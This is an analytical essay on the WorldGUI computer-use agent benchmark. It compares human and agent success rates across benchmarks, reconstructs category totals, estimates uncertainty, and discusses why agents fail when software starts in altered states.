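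I find this baseline easier to interpret than WorldGUI's, because none of the people had helped to build the test. But a task counts as a success only if it gets full marks on a detailed marking scheme, and the people's partial score was 90%, so they must have nearly succeeded on many of the tasks they failed. Gandhi and colleagues checked an earlier version of the marking by having annotators produce attempts of different quality. Of the attempts meant to be perfect, 88.9% received full marks. The rest lost marks because the annotator had made a slip, such as editing the wrong slide, because the marking was stricter than the annotator on a matter of taste, or because the AI model that judged the pictures made a mistake. So the marking may explain part of the people's 20% failure rate, and some of the agents' failures.

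The 35-point gap in PPT-Eval also applies only to agents that work through the screen. When Claude Opus 4.5 edited the presentation files with code instead, it completed 62% of the tasks, 18 points below the same human experts.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,910 very short tasks, each about one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. One person carried out every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording. Two more people did the same for a sample of 278 tasks, and all three completed every task in that sample.

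This 100% is a different kind of figure from OSWorld's 72.36%. People had two recorded passes at each task, and the better successful one counted. The researchers had also used the original recordings to find and repair broken tasks before including them, so an unsolvable task was unlikely to remain. The recordings mainly provide a standard of efficiency. The average task took 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds. The three people's action counts differed by about 5%, while agents used between 1.27 and 3.02 times as many actions as people on the tasks they completed. Guan and colleagues call the recordings practical references and don't claim that they are the fastest possible.

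People did far worse in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks. It tests a different kind of office work, answering questions from about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins, and the agents search the documents with text-based tools instead of clicking through programs. Three people answered 30 questions under time pressure, with the same instructions as the agents. They got 34.6% right when they had to search the whole collection and 51.1% when they were given the right pages.

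Agents built on the leading models of early 2026 averaged 34.1% with the whole collection. Their score covers the 133 questions in *OfficeQA Pro*, while the people's 30 came from the fuller version of the benchmark, so the difference between the two scores would be misleading. Still, there's no sign here of the large human lead found in WorldGUI or PPT-Eval. Computers can search thousands of pages much faster than people can. The time limit probably hurt the people too, since they missed nearly half the answers even when they were given the right pages.

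| Benchmark | People | Knowledge and help | Time and attempts | Human success | Best agent in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGUI | Four students who built the benchmark | Trained on the software; one video | Not given | 85.3% | 45.8% |
| OSWorld | Computer science students | Described as new to the software; no tutorial | Some tasks took 15 minutes or more | 72.36% | 12.24% |
| PPT-Eval | Four professionals and a graduate student | Mixed PowerPoint skills | Not given | 80% | 45% by screen, 62% by code |
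| ComponentBench | Three annotators | Tasks of a few clicks | Shorter successful pass of two | 100% of 278 tasks | 95.1% with extra tools, 87.4% from screenshots |
| OfficeQA Pro | Three annotators | Same instructions as the agents | Timed | 34.6%, or 51.1% with the right pages | Not comparable |

Human success rates range from about a third to 100% because the studies used different tasks and asked different things of their participants.

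### Novices, briefed users, professionals and the best possible result

*FinQA* (2021) shows how much a human baseline depends on who takes part. Its questions require arithmetic on figures from company reports. The researchers hired two finance professionals, who answered about 91% of a sample correctly. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk answered about 51% of the same kind of question correctly. A model that scored 70% would be well above or well below the human baseline, depending on which group the researchers used.

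It helps to separate four kinds of baseline, because each of them answers a different question.

A novice baseline, which OSWorld's is meant to be, measures how well people do with software that is new to them. You can use it to judge whether an agent would do better than a user working things out alone, which is a realistic alternative for someone who opens an image editor twice a year. It is much less useful for judging whether the agent could replace someone who uses the program every day.

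WorldGUI's protocol is meant to measure how well a briefed user performs, meaning a competent person who has just had the task explained, roughly like a new colleague or a temporary worker. The comparison shows whether an agent can turn an explanation into correct actions as reliably as a person can. The protocol suits a benchmark about altered starting states because the person knows the usual procedure and mainly has to notice what is different. The students' inside knowledge is the main reason to doubt that a typical briefed user would reach 85.3%.

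A professional baseline would test accountants on Excel and video editors on editing software. An employer who wants to hand over a whole job needs this baseline. None of the computer-use benchmarks in the table has one, although PPT-Eval includes professionals who probably make slides as part of their work. General office skills are not always a good substitute. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, people with ordinary office skills answered 78.6% of the Word questions correctly but only 45.9% of the Excel ones. The paper describes the Excel figure as a poorer guide to what one person could attain and leaves testing specialists to future work.

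Finally, researchers can try to measure people's best performance by giving them plenty of time and letting them check their work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a human baseline of 82.8% accuracy, from annotators who worked full-time for several weeks with no time pressure and instructions to double-check every answer. The paper treats this as an upper bound on how reliable analysts would be in similar jobs, where deadlines are tighter. The recordings in *ComponentBench* serve a similar purpose for clicking and dragging. Such a baseline helps show whether tasks are possible and how much room for improvement is left, but it is too strict to represent how people normally work.

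None of the four is the correct baseline in general, but measuring one and describing it as another misleads readers. WorldGUI's term "expert" suggests a professional baseline, so a reader who saw only the main results table would probably assume the 85.3% came from people who use each program for a living.

### What researchers should publish about the people

WorldGUI includes a human baseline, which most benchmarks lack. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers on language-model benchmarks, found that 146 papers had a human baseline and 305 did not. The WorldGUI paper also needs to describe its baseline well enough for readers to interpret it.

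McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, companies and other organisations before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They think many of its points apply to other fields, and the ones about people clearly do. Under the standard, researchers who use a human baseline should describe who the people were, how they were recruited, how the researchers got them to perform well, how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's.

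Zhao and colleagues describe their human experts fairly well in the appendix. They give the students' level of study, mention their training, and publish the full list of who created and tested what, which is more than many papers offer. They don't report how much each student had used each program before. They could easily have asked, and we would then know how much of the 85.3% the video could explain.

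The paper explains less clearly how the human test differed from the AI's. The phrase "similar to the model" obscures the fact that people saw the video while agents got subtitles. The paper states how many attempts agents were allowed, but it gives no such limit for people and doesn't indicate whether a student who made a mistake could start again. The students also seem to have recorded their own results, and an outside judge might have been stricter.

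The human success rate also comes without a margin of error. Treating the 611 tasks as independent gives a margin of about plus or minus 3 percentage points. But versions of the same goal aren't independent, and in the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, the margin is 6 to 7 points. Neither figure accounts for the choice of testers, and four other people might have done noticeably better or worse. These uncertainties don't cast doubt on a gap of 39.5 points, but they would matter a great deal for an agent that scored 80%.

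The paper describes the training and the single viewing but doesn't mention a time limit or any incentive to perform well. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test itself. Even if Zhao and colleagues reported these details, they would still need different testers to avoid the problem of the students' inside knowledge.

*AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about collections of workplace documents, shows that a small team can do this with fairly little effort. Its human testers were graduate researchers who answered only 40 questions. *AGORA* sampled these at random, but in a way that kept the models' scores close to their scores on the full benchmark, so that the sample wouldn't be unusually easy or hard. The testers had the same search tool as the agents, couldn't see the reference answers and never worked on questions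 they had helped to write. They got 82.5% right, against 60.0% for the best model on the same questions.

After the test, the testers reviewed all 40 questions with the reference reasoning and confirmed every answer, including the answers to questions they had first got wrong. The human failures in *AGORA* were therefore human mistakes, not faulty questions. The same check on the 90 tasks that WorldGUI's testers failed would take a few days at most and would show how many of those tasks a person can complete.

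## How the gap grows when the starting state changes

Across all WorldGUI tasks, people completed 85.3% and the best agent completed 45.8%. The agent was the benchmark team's own WorldGUI-Agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Its success rate was 54% of the human rate, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as less than half.

These results are for an older generation of agents. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and nobody seems to have published WorldGUI results for a newer model. Zhao and colleagues' project page doesn't list any. Scores on WindowsAgentArena, another benchmark of Windows tasks, give an idea of how much agents have improved. WorldGUI-Agent completed 31.2% of the WindowsAgentArena tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent, gives a score of 66.2% for a model that anyone can download. The test conditions differed, but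 that is unlikely to explain a score twice as high. A current agent would probably score well above 45.8% on WorldGUI.

### Ordinary and altered starts compared

The overall rates mix the 111 meta tasks with the 500 augmented ones. Zhao and colleagues give separate percentages for the two kinds of task in each of five software categories, but they publish a total only for WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 on the augmented tasks, which is 205 out of 500. Anyone can work out the other totals, because each percentage fits only one whole number of tasks. For instance, the agent completed 37.6% of the 218 augmented office tasks. This must mean 82 tasks, since 81 would be 37.2% and 83 would be 38.1%. Adding up the categories reproduces the published total and gives the others:

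| | Meta tasks (111) | Augmented tasks (500) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 102 (91.9%) | 419 (83.8%) | 8.1 |
| WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 | 75 (67.6%) | 205 (41.0%) | 26.6 |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.3 | 42.8 | |

So the gap is 18.5 points wider when the starting state changes. The mix of software doesn't explain this. If the augmented tasks had the same mix of categories as the meta tasks, the agent would score 41.1% on them instead of 41.0%, and people 84.0% instead of 83.8%.

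The overall gap of 39.5 points therefore depends on how many variants the annotators wrote for each goal. If they had written one instead of four or five, and success rates had stayed the same, the gap would be about 34 points.

If the variants are spread evenly across tasks, the agent failed at least about 39% of the altered versions of tasks it had completed from the ordinary start. It passed 75 of the 111 meta tasks, which would have about 338 variants between them, and it succeeded on 205 augmented tasks in total. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 9% for people.

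The agent compares more favorably with people on the relative increase in failure rate. People's rate doubled, from 8.1% to 16.2%, while the agent's nearly doubled, from 32.4% to 59.0%. But the agent's rate had less room to multiply because it was already high on the meta tasks. Statisticians often compare odds (successes divided by failures) to reduce this problem. The agent's odds of success fell by a factor of 3.0 and people's by a factor of 2.2, but chance could easily produce that difference because people failed only nine meta tasks.

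Percentage points are the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to use an agent, since they show how many more jobs will go wrong. On that measure, altered starts clearly hurt the agent more than the students. But the results are weaker evidence that people are fundamentally better at adapting, especially because the students knew somebody had planted the alterations and may have practised each goal on its meta task first.

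### Why 500 variants are not 500 separate tests

Variants of one goal aren't independent tests, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 611 independent tasks. The margin of error on the agent's 26.6-point drop would be about plus or minus 10 points if all the tasks were independent, and about 13 if all variants of a goal succeeded or failed together. The agent's drop is too large to be chance in either case. People's 8.1-point drop is less certain, with a margin of 6 to 8.5 points. The margin on the 18.5-point widening of the gap is between 11 and 15 points, so the gap almost certainly grows, but it could grow by much less or much more than 18.5 points.

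Li and colleagues handled this problem better in their study of coding agents that inherit unfinished work. Their tasks have one to three starting states each, and they averaged the results within each task before averaging across tasks, so every task counted equally. WorldGUI's totals give more weight to goals for which the annotators thought of more alterations. The published percentages aren't detailed enough to correct this, but WorldGUI's team could easily do so from its records of individual runs.

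### Other agents lose ground too

The same reconstruction works for most of the other agents in the WorldGUI results. The last column shows the drop as a share of the success rate on meta tasks.

| | Meta tasks | Augmented tasks | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 83.8% | 8.1 | 9% |
| WorldGUI-Agent, GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% | 26.6 | 39% |
| WorldGUI-Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 31.0% | 27.6 | 47% |
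| Agent S2, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 13.2 | 29% |
| WorldGUI-Agent, GPT-4o | 43.2% | 22.2% | 21.0 | 49% |
| WorldGUI-Agent, Gemini 2.0 | 29.7% | 16.8% | 12.9 | 43% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.6 | 58% |

Every agent lost a larger share of its successes than people did. Weak agents can appear robust if you look only at the points lost. For example, WorldGUI-Agent lost fewer points with Gemini 2.0 than with GPT-5.1, but with Gemini 2.0 it had far fewer successes to lose. *AndroidReality* (2026), which tested eight phone agents with and without disturbances, gives the same caution about an agent that lost unusually little but had completed only 43.1% of the undisturbed tasks.

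Agent S2, a general framework for operating computers, lost the smallest share of any agent. This is surprising because WorldGUI-Agent was the one designed for altered starting states. In File Explorer, Agent S2 did slightly better on the augmented tasks (22 of 34) than on the meta tasks (6 of 10), although ten tasks are too few to show a real advantage.

The comparison in the table isn't quite fair, since the two frameworks ran on different models. Zhao and colleagues also tested both with Claude Sonnet 4 on five of the ten applications. WorldGUI-Agent completed 30 of the 53 meta tasks and 81 of the 236 augmented ones, so its success rate fell from 56.6% to 34.3%. Agent S2 completed 20 and 65, so its rate fell from 37.7% to 27.5%. WorldGUI-Agent did better on both kinds of task, but its success rate fell proportionally more when the starting state changed.

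An agent's success from an ordinary start can be a poor guide to its success from an altered one. WorldGUI-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Agent S2 by more than 13 points on meta tasks but was slightly behind it on augmented tasks. Li and colleagues found a bigger reversal on their code-repository tasks. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash had the highest success rate from a clean start, at 72.2%, but succeeded only 20.0% of the time when it inherited another agent's faulty work. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol fell from 65.6% to 33.5%, but rose from third place to first. In *RealGUINoise*, agents with identical scores on undisturbed tasks had very different scores once the interface became noisy.

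### Which alterations do the most damage

WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 did worst when it had to take extra steps and best when some of the work was already done:

| Alteration | Listed tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-step: an unrelated state to get out of | 255 | 87 | 34.1% |
| Adjust-step: a small, possibly misleading change | 130 | 56 | 43.1% |
| Trim-step: some steps already complete | 119 | 62 | 52.1% |

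The listed tasks add up to 504, not 500, but four extra tasks aren't enough to change the order. The difference between add-step and trim-step tasks is probably real, but adjust-step tasks are close enough to both that their middle position could be due to chance.

The extra length of add-step tasks explains only a little of the drop in success rate. WorldGUI tasks average about six steps. If an agent completes 67.6% of six-step tasks and each step is equally hard, it should complete about 63% of seven-step tasks. The actual rate on add-step tasks was 34.1%, so most of the drop must come from the difficulty of noticing that the software is in the wrong state and working out how to correct it.

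Trim-step tasks leave the agent with less to do. By the same rough calculation, it should complete about 72% of them if one step is already done, but it completed 52.1%, about 15 points lower than from the ordinary start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that trim-step tasks are the easiest alterations because the screen stays closer to its usual state. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why the agent was less likely to finish a task when part of it was already done.

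When the right cells are already highlighted, a person has less work to do, but an agent can lose its place in its plan or undo the finished step by repeating it. The three types of task don't cover exactly the same goals, though, so some of the differences between them may come from the software. The human results also aren't available by type of alteration. People may have found the add-step tasks hardest too, in which case the gap might not be widest there.

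### Why agents fail from altered starts

Zhao and colleagues give examples of the common failures but don't count them, so nobody knows how much of the 26.6 points each cause accounts for. Still, their examples and other researchers' work make some causes much more plausible than others.

Controls hidden behind something else are the clearest case. One task is to turn on Storage Sense, a Windows feature that frees disk space. The first step is to click "System" in the Settings program, but in the altered version an open drop-down list covers that button. A person would close the list by clicking an empty part of the window or clearing the search box. WorldGUI-Agent uses a program called a parser to list the visible controls, and the parser leaves out the covered button. Without that button in the list, the agent may carry on with the wrong plan or stop early.

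This sort of failure also occurs outside WorldGUI. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures, about a quarter, to cases where the agent's picture of the interface didn't match the live screen. The missing information included whether something was in the way, which window was accepting input, and whether a dialog box was open. Without such information from its tools, an agent can't plan around an obstacle.

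The failure in the Excel task with A2 to K2 already highlighted is subtler. The agent sees the screen but misreads it and merges the wrong row. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes similar mistakes by agents that had tried to return to an earlier state and ended up in a slightly different one. One agent was changing a document's font and believed the list of fonts was still open. It scrolled down to look for Times New Roman, although a terminal window was covering the list. Another agent had to right-align some text. The pointer was already on the alignment button, and the agent clicked it without selecting the text first.

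In both cases the agent acted on the state it expected. WorldGUI's instructional videos probably make this more likely, since their subtitles describe the usual steps. The first screenshot helps the agent correct for this while it plans. If the video includes opening the Layout tab in Word but the screenshot shows it already open, the planner can skip that step.

It is unknown how much the subtitles mislead the agent. The published test without subtitles appears to cover only meta tasks, for which the subtitles are accurate. Running the augmented tasks without subtitles would be an easy and useful experiment. If the agent's success rate then dropped less, part of what WorldGUI measures would be the effect of following slightly wrong instructions, which people also received but handled better.

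Agents have particular trouble recognising that a step, or the whole task, is finished. *GUITAR* (2026), a study of how agents move from one screen to the next, lists this among the main types of failure, along with missing small changes on the screen and repeating actions as a result. The difficulty persists even when the agent has excellent information. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents written tutorials for 360 OSWorld tasks. At each step the model proposed three actions and chose one. In some runs the researchers first tried each action on the virtual machine and showed the model real screenshots of the results, up to three steps ahead.

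This perfect foresight made almost no difference. With the model Qwen3.8-27B and a 50-step limit, the success rate was 71.0% without the future screenshots and between 70.1% and 72.3% with them. Nguyen and colleagues examined the failures and found that a major problem was that the model couldn't tell from the screenshots whether it was making progress or had succeeded. That fits WorldGUI's trim-step results, because an agent that can't recognise a finished step won't benefit from having it done in advance.

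An agent's most common type of failure can vary by benchmark. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) used an AI judge to label the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on three benchmarks. Misreading the screen was the most common failure on only one, a set of recorded screenshots. On a benchmark of live web tasks, the agent most often failed at grounding, or finding the right place to click.

Some of the failures that Zhao and colleagues describe have little to do with starting states. In one task, the agent can't drag a slider precisely enough to set the brightness of a computer's decorative lights to 70%. In another, it can't tell which picture in an unlabelled menu is the "center" option. In a third, it should type "RA" into the box beside "Replace with", but it clicks on those words because the parser has given it the position of the words instead of the box. These weaknesses would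 also cause failures from an ordinary start, so they help explain the 24.3-point gap on meta tasks but do little to explain why the gap grows.

### The three checks in WorldGUI-Agent

WorldGUI-Agent is designed to prevent these failures by checking its work at three points. The same model plans, acts and does most of the checking, with a different prompt for each job.

The first check comes after the agent has written its plan. The model looks for wrong, missing or redundant steps, and writes a corrected plan with its reasons. In a published example, the task is to put a whole Word document into two columns, and the check adds a step to select all the text. (Word applies columns to an entire single-section document anyway, so the extra step is harmless but unnecessary.)

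The second check is the comparison with the screen before each step. If the screenshot isn't clear enough, the agent crops the relevant part of the screen and looks again. In the Excel task with A1 to K1 already selected, the agent should notice the selection during this check and skip to the merge button.

In the third check, the model compares screenshots from before and after each action to check whether it worked. If it didn't, the agent locates the control again and tries a corrected action, up to three times. When the agent clicks cell A18, for example, it can confirm the result from the highlighted cell and the "A18" in the box above the sheet.

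The three checks took 77 seconds of one 130-second Settings task, or about 60% of the total. Agent S2 completed the same task with the same model in 109 seconds.

To see how much each check contributes, the researchers removed the checks one at a time (an ablation) from the GPT-4o version of the agent. The overall rates below are theirs, and the other two columns come from adding up their results by category.

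| Version with GPT-4o | Meta tasks | Augmented tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 43.2% | 22.2% | 26.0% |
| Without the check of the plan | 29.7% | 16.0% | 18.5% |
| Without the check before each step | 29.7% | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Without the check after each action | 13.5% | 8.8% | 9.7% |

The check after each action matters by far the most. An agent that only plans and acts, with no checks, scored 8.5% overall. Adding only the other two checks raised the score to 9.7%. A better plan seems to help little if the agent doesn't notice that it missed the button.

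Removing the checks one at a time lowers the score by 7.5, 6.2 and 16.3 points. These drops total 30 points, more than the full agent's score, so the three contributions overlap and can't be added together. The scores of 18.5% and 19.8% differ by only eight tasks, too few to show that checking the plan matters more than checking each step.

The table's results without the plan check also need some caution, because they match those of the full agent with Gemini 2.0 to the decimal place in nine of ten categories. The two rows use different models, so a copying error between the rows seems more likely than a coincidence.

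### What the ablation can show about causes

The ablation is good evidence that checking helped this agent, but much weaker evidence that the checks deal with altered starting states in particular. Removing the check before each step lowered the success rate by 13.5 points on meta tasks and only 4.6 on augmented ones, though the check should help most on augmented tasks because its purpose is to notice when the screen doesn't match the plan. The full agent lost 49% of its success rate when the starting state changed, while the version without this check lost 41%.

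This may be because meta tasks also go off plan. An agent can click the wrong thing or open a menu by accident, and programs often remember settings from an earlier session. A check designed for altered starts will catch many of these problems too. Alternatively, the augmented tasks may contain problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve even with a warning from the check that something was wrong.

A breakdown by type of alteration would be more informative. If the check before each step helps the agent recognise finished work, removing it should hurt performance most on trim-step tasks. The ablation doesn't include this breakdown, although the researchers have the data for it.

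The check after each action also gives the agent up to three corrected tries at an action that failed. Some of the 16.3 points may come from those retries and not from the model's judgment about whether they were needed. In *AndroidReality*, phone agents were fairly resilient when an action was delayed or didn't register, because they naturally tried it again. Testing WorldGUI-Agent with automatic retries but no checking would separate the two effects.

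GPT-4o is also old enough that its results may not apply to current models. The study by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that extra checking helps newer models less. Without a tutorial, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate went from 65.7% to 65.1% when it chose between three proposed actions instead of taking one. With a tutorial, the same kind of check raised it from 68.2% to 71.0%. The comparison is loose, because choosing between actions beforehand isn't the same as looking at the result afterwards. Still, WorldGUI-Agent's checks tripled GPT-4o's score, and there is little reason to expect them to do the same for a 2026 model.

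### Whether newer agents cope better

Research from 2026 suggests that better models still have trouble with unexpected states, partly because they don't try to recover. Bang and colleagues took successful runs on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, stopped them partway through, and performed actions that took the agent off course. They then tested whether the agent could get back to the earlier state. They judged this by replaying the rest of the original run and checking that it still completed the task, so a hidden change to a file or setting would count against the agent.

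Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rarely returned to the earlier state on their own. Telling agents to go back and showing them the target screen raised the success rate by about 18 points on average. The strongest models improved the most, so they evidently had some ability to recover that they weren't using. However, an agent can sometimes finish a task without going back, so failing to return doesn't necessarily mean failing the whole task.

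Agents specially trained to operate computers improved much less. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on long sequences of correct actions gives agents little practice at fixing mistakes. This might also help explain why UI-TARS-1.5, a specialised model, lost a larger share of its success rate on WorldGUI than any other agent in the table.

So far, telling agents to recover has produced at most small gains on complete tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8% on OSWorld, which is within the variation between runs. EvoCUA-32B, one of the specialised agents, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, since a failed attempt to go back can leave the software in a worse state.

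Even an agent that spots the problem may not fix it. Li and colleagues found that coding agents given faulty work all looked at the inherited changes. They often opened the files that the earlier agent should have edited but left them unchanged. In 11 of 30 failed runs examined, GPT-6-Sol correctly identified the fault and tried to repair it, while three other agents did so in at most two of 30. GPT-6-Sol's success rate was still 32 points lower when it inherited faulty work than when it started clean.

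Training agents on mismatched instructions may be a more promising approach. Tencent's researchers trained UI-Mate on demonstrations that match the screen, differ from it or are unrelated to it, so that the model would rely on the screen over the demonstration. This is close to what WorldGUI's augmented tasks require. On 33 long office tasks, a demonstration raised UI-Mate's success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%, but each demonstration showed the same task the agent had to do. For another 45 tasks, the researchers have collected demonstrations of similar but different tasks. Results on those would better indicate whether the training helps when the screen and the instructions disagree.

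## Success rates in office, web, coding, media and system tasks

Changing the starting state widened the gap in all five of WorldGUI's software categories. The table compares people with the best agent overall, WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1. The numbers in brackets are the counts of meta and augmented tasks in each category.

| Category | People, meta | Agent, meta | Gap | People, augmented | Agent, augmented | Gap |
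|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (45, 218) | 88.9% | 64.4% | 24.5 | 83.5% | 37.6% | 45.9 |
| Windows settings and files (24, 89) | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5 | 89.9% | 40.4% | 49.5 |
| Web (21, 99) | 95.2% | 85.7% | 9.5 | 80.8% | 53.5% | 27.3 |
| Coding (11, 45) | 81.8% | 63.6% | 18.2 | 77.8% | 46.7% | 31.1 |
| Media (10, 49) | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 | 85.7% | 26.5% | 59.2 |

"Coding" here means changing settings and making small edits in Visual Studio Code, so the 31-point gap doesn't measure programming ability.

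From the ordinary start, the agent did about equally well in all four desktop categories, with success rates between 60% and 64.4%. The gap between people and the agent ranges from 18 percentage points in coding to 37.5 in Windows, nearly all because human success rates varied. One student completed 9 of the 11 coding tasks, while two others completed all 24 Windows tasks between them. Either the Windows tasks are easier for people or those two students were better testers.

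Human success on web tasks fell 14 points when the starting state changed, more than in any other category, which also narrowed the gap between humans and AI. If it had fallen only 5 points, as it did in office programs, the web gap on augmented tasks would be about 36 points instead of 27.

### Do agents do better on the web?

Zhao and colleagues write that every agent scores higher on web tasks than on desktop tasks. This is true of the desktop tasks combined, but not of every desktop category. Even with the categories combined, the difference was small for UI-TARS-1.5, which completed 12.5% of the web tasks and 12.2% of the desktop tasks.

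Eight of the ten agents in the results did best on the web, both on the meta tasks and on the augmented tasks, which change the starting state. Agent S2, the clearest exception, completed 70.8% of the Windows meta tasks and 52.4% of the web ones, and its success rate on the augmented tasks was 14 points higher in Windows than on the web. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 16.1% of the augmented tasks in office programs and 9.1% of those on the web.

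The paper also describes the advantage of web tasks over Windows tasks as growing on the augmented tasks, but for WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1, that advantage shrank from 23 points to 13.

An agent's design can affect its success rate more than the task category does. With both frameworks running on Claude Sonnet 4, Agent S2 completed 22 of the 34 augmented File Explorer tasks and WorldGUI-Agent completed 9. In PowerPoint, Agent S2 completed 10 of 53 tasks and WorldGUI-Agent completed 28. PowerPoint was therefore harder than File Explorer for Agent S2 but easier for WorldGUI-Agent, so testing only one agent would not show which category is harder in general.

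The best agent overall isn't the best in every category. Comparing people with Agent S2 on augmented Windows tasks narrows the gap from 49.5 points to 30, which is close to the gap on the web.

### How much the small categories can show

On the meta tasks, people beat the agent by two tasks out of 21 on the web, two out of 11 in coding and three out of 10 in media. Percentages make these differences look more certain than they are. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty that works reasonably well for small counts, gives the range of underlying success rates that would fit the observed result.

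| Category and start | People | 95% interval | Agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, meta | 9 of 11 | 52–95% | 7 of 11 | 35–85% |
| Media, meta | 9 of 10 | 60–98% | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Web, meta | 20 of 21 | 77–99% | 18 of 21 | 65–95% |
| Windows, meta | 24 of 24 | 86–100% | 15 of 24 | 43–79% |
| Coding, augmented | 35 of 45 | 64–87% | 21 of 45 | 33–61% |
| Media, augmented | 42 of 49 | 73–93% | 13 of 49 | 16–40% |

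The first three pairs of intervals overlap widely, so the meta tasks alone aren't enough to show that people are better than the agent at coding, media or web tasks. The Windows meta tasks and the augmented tasks give firmer evidence.

Even so, the intervals for the augmented tasks are too narrow, because variants of one goal aren't independent. This matters most when comparing categories. The media gap on augmented tasks is 32 points wider than the web gap. The margin of error on that difference is about 20 points if all the tasks are independent, and about 44 if all the variants of a goal succeed or fail together. The true margin is somewhere in between, so media is probably harder than the web for this agent, but the WorldGUI results aren't conclusive.

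The same student supplied the coding and media baselines, so they can be compared with each other, but the media gap may partly reflect that student's skill with VLC.

### Task length

VLC tasks average 10.8 steps and Visual Studio Code tasks 4.4, so an agent has more chances to go wrong in VLC. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, so that its success rate on a task of n steps is pⁿ. Its 26.5% on augmented media tasks then corresponds to about 88% per step, because 0.884 to the power of 10.8 is 0.265. The same calculation for the other categories gives:

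| Category | Average steps | Agent's success, augmented | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 6.3 | 53.5% | 91% |
| Media | 10.8 | 26.5% | 88% |
| Windows | 6.3 | 40.4% | 87% |
| Coding | 4.4 | 46.7% | 84% |
| Office | 5.3 | 37.6% | 83% |

By this calculation, media is the agent's second-best category, and the agent would complete about 58% of media tasks if they were as short as coding tasks. The length of VLC tasks might therefore explain all of its poor media result.

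This explanation doesn't work for the web, where tasks are as long as in Windows and longer than in office programs, yet the agent succeeded more often. The pattern is also absent with another model. With Claude Sonnet 4, WorldGUI-Agent completed 14 of the 49 augmented VLC tasks and 13 of the 45 augmented Visual Studio Code tasks, or 29% in both cases, despite the difference in length.

Task length alone can't explain the gap, since people did well on the long media tasks. Their 85.7% success rate in media corresponds to nearly 99% per step. A small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference in success over eleven steps, so a benchmark with longer media tasks will show a wider media gap even if the agent is no worse at using media software.

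### The same categories on WindowsAgentArena

*Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, about two thirds of them adapted from OSWorld. A person working without help completed 74.5% of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues later tested WorldGUI-Agent on these tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and listed Agent S2's results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for comparison.

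| Category | Tasks | Person | WorldGUI-Agent | Agent S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 43 | 75.8% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Web | 30 | 76.7% | 53.3% | 16.4% |
| Windows system | 24 | 83.3% | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Coding | 24 | 68.4% | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| Media | 21 | 42.8% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Small Windows utilities | 12 | 91.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

WorldGUI-Agent's gap with humans is narrowest here on media tasks, at 14 points, although media had the widest gap on WorldGUI's augmented tasks. The gap is smaller mainly because the human success rate was 43% here, half the 86% on WorldGUI's VLC tasks. With the same model, the agent completed 29% of the media tasks here and 24% of WorldGUI's VLC tasks.

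The size of the media gap seems to depend heavily on what people have to do and how much help they get. WorldGUI's tester had training and an instructional video, and its media tasks were mostly about editing and converting videos. The person in WindowsAgentArena had no help, and many of the VLC tasks concern obscure settings, such as removing the cone icon from the splash screen or making the volume slider black. A few seem impossible, including a request to match a video's brightness to the lighting in the room.

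On office tasks, the success rate fell instead. WorldGUI-Agent completed 37% of WorldGUI's office tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 3 of the 43 (7%) in WindowsAgentArena. WindowsAgentArena uses LibreOffice instead of Microsoft Office, and its spreadsheet tasks include pivot tables and charts, which are harder than merging cells. Office tasks evidently vary too much for results on one benchmark to carry over to another.

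On WindowsAgentArena, Zhao and colleagues' agent completed 53.3% of web tasks, not far above its 45.8% on Windows system tasks. They cite the benchmark as further evidence that the web is easier than the desktop, but their web browsing figure, 11 of 17, covers only the Chrome tasks. The agent completed 5 of 13 in Microsoft Edge. Agent S2 did far worse there on the web than on coding or system tasks, and on WorldGUI it also did worse on the web than in Windows.

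### Labels, icons and familiarity

Bonatti and colleagues suggest that agents do better where the interface is mostly text, as in browsers and system settings, and worse where it relies on icons and keyboard shortcuts, as in office programs. This seems plausible, because a model can match the words of an instruction to the words on a button, but an unlabelled icon has no words to match.

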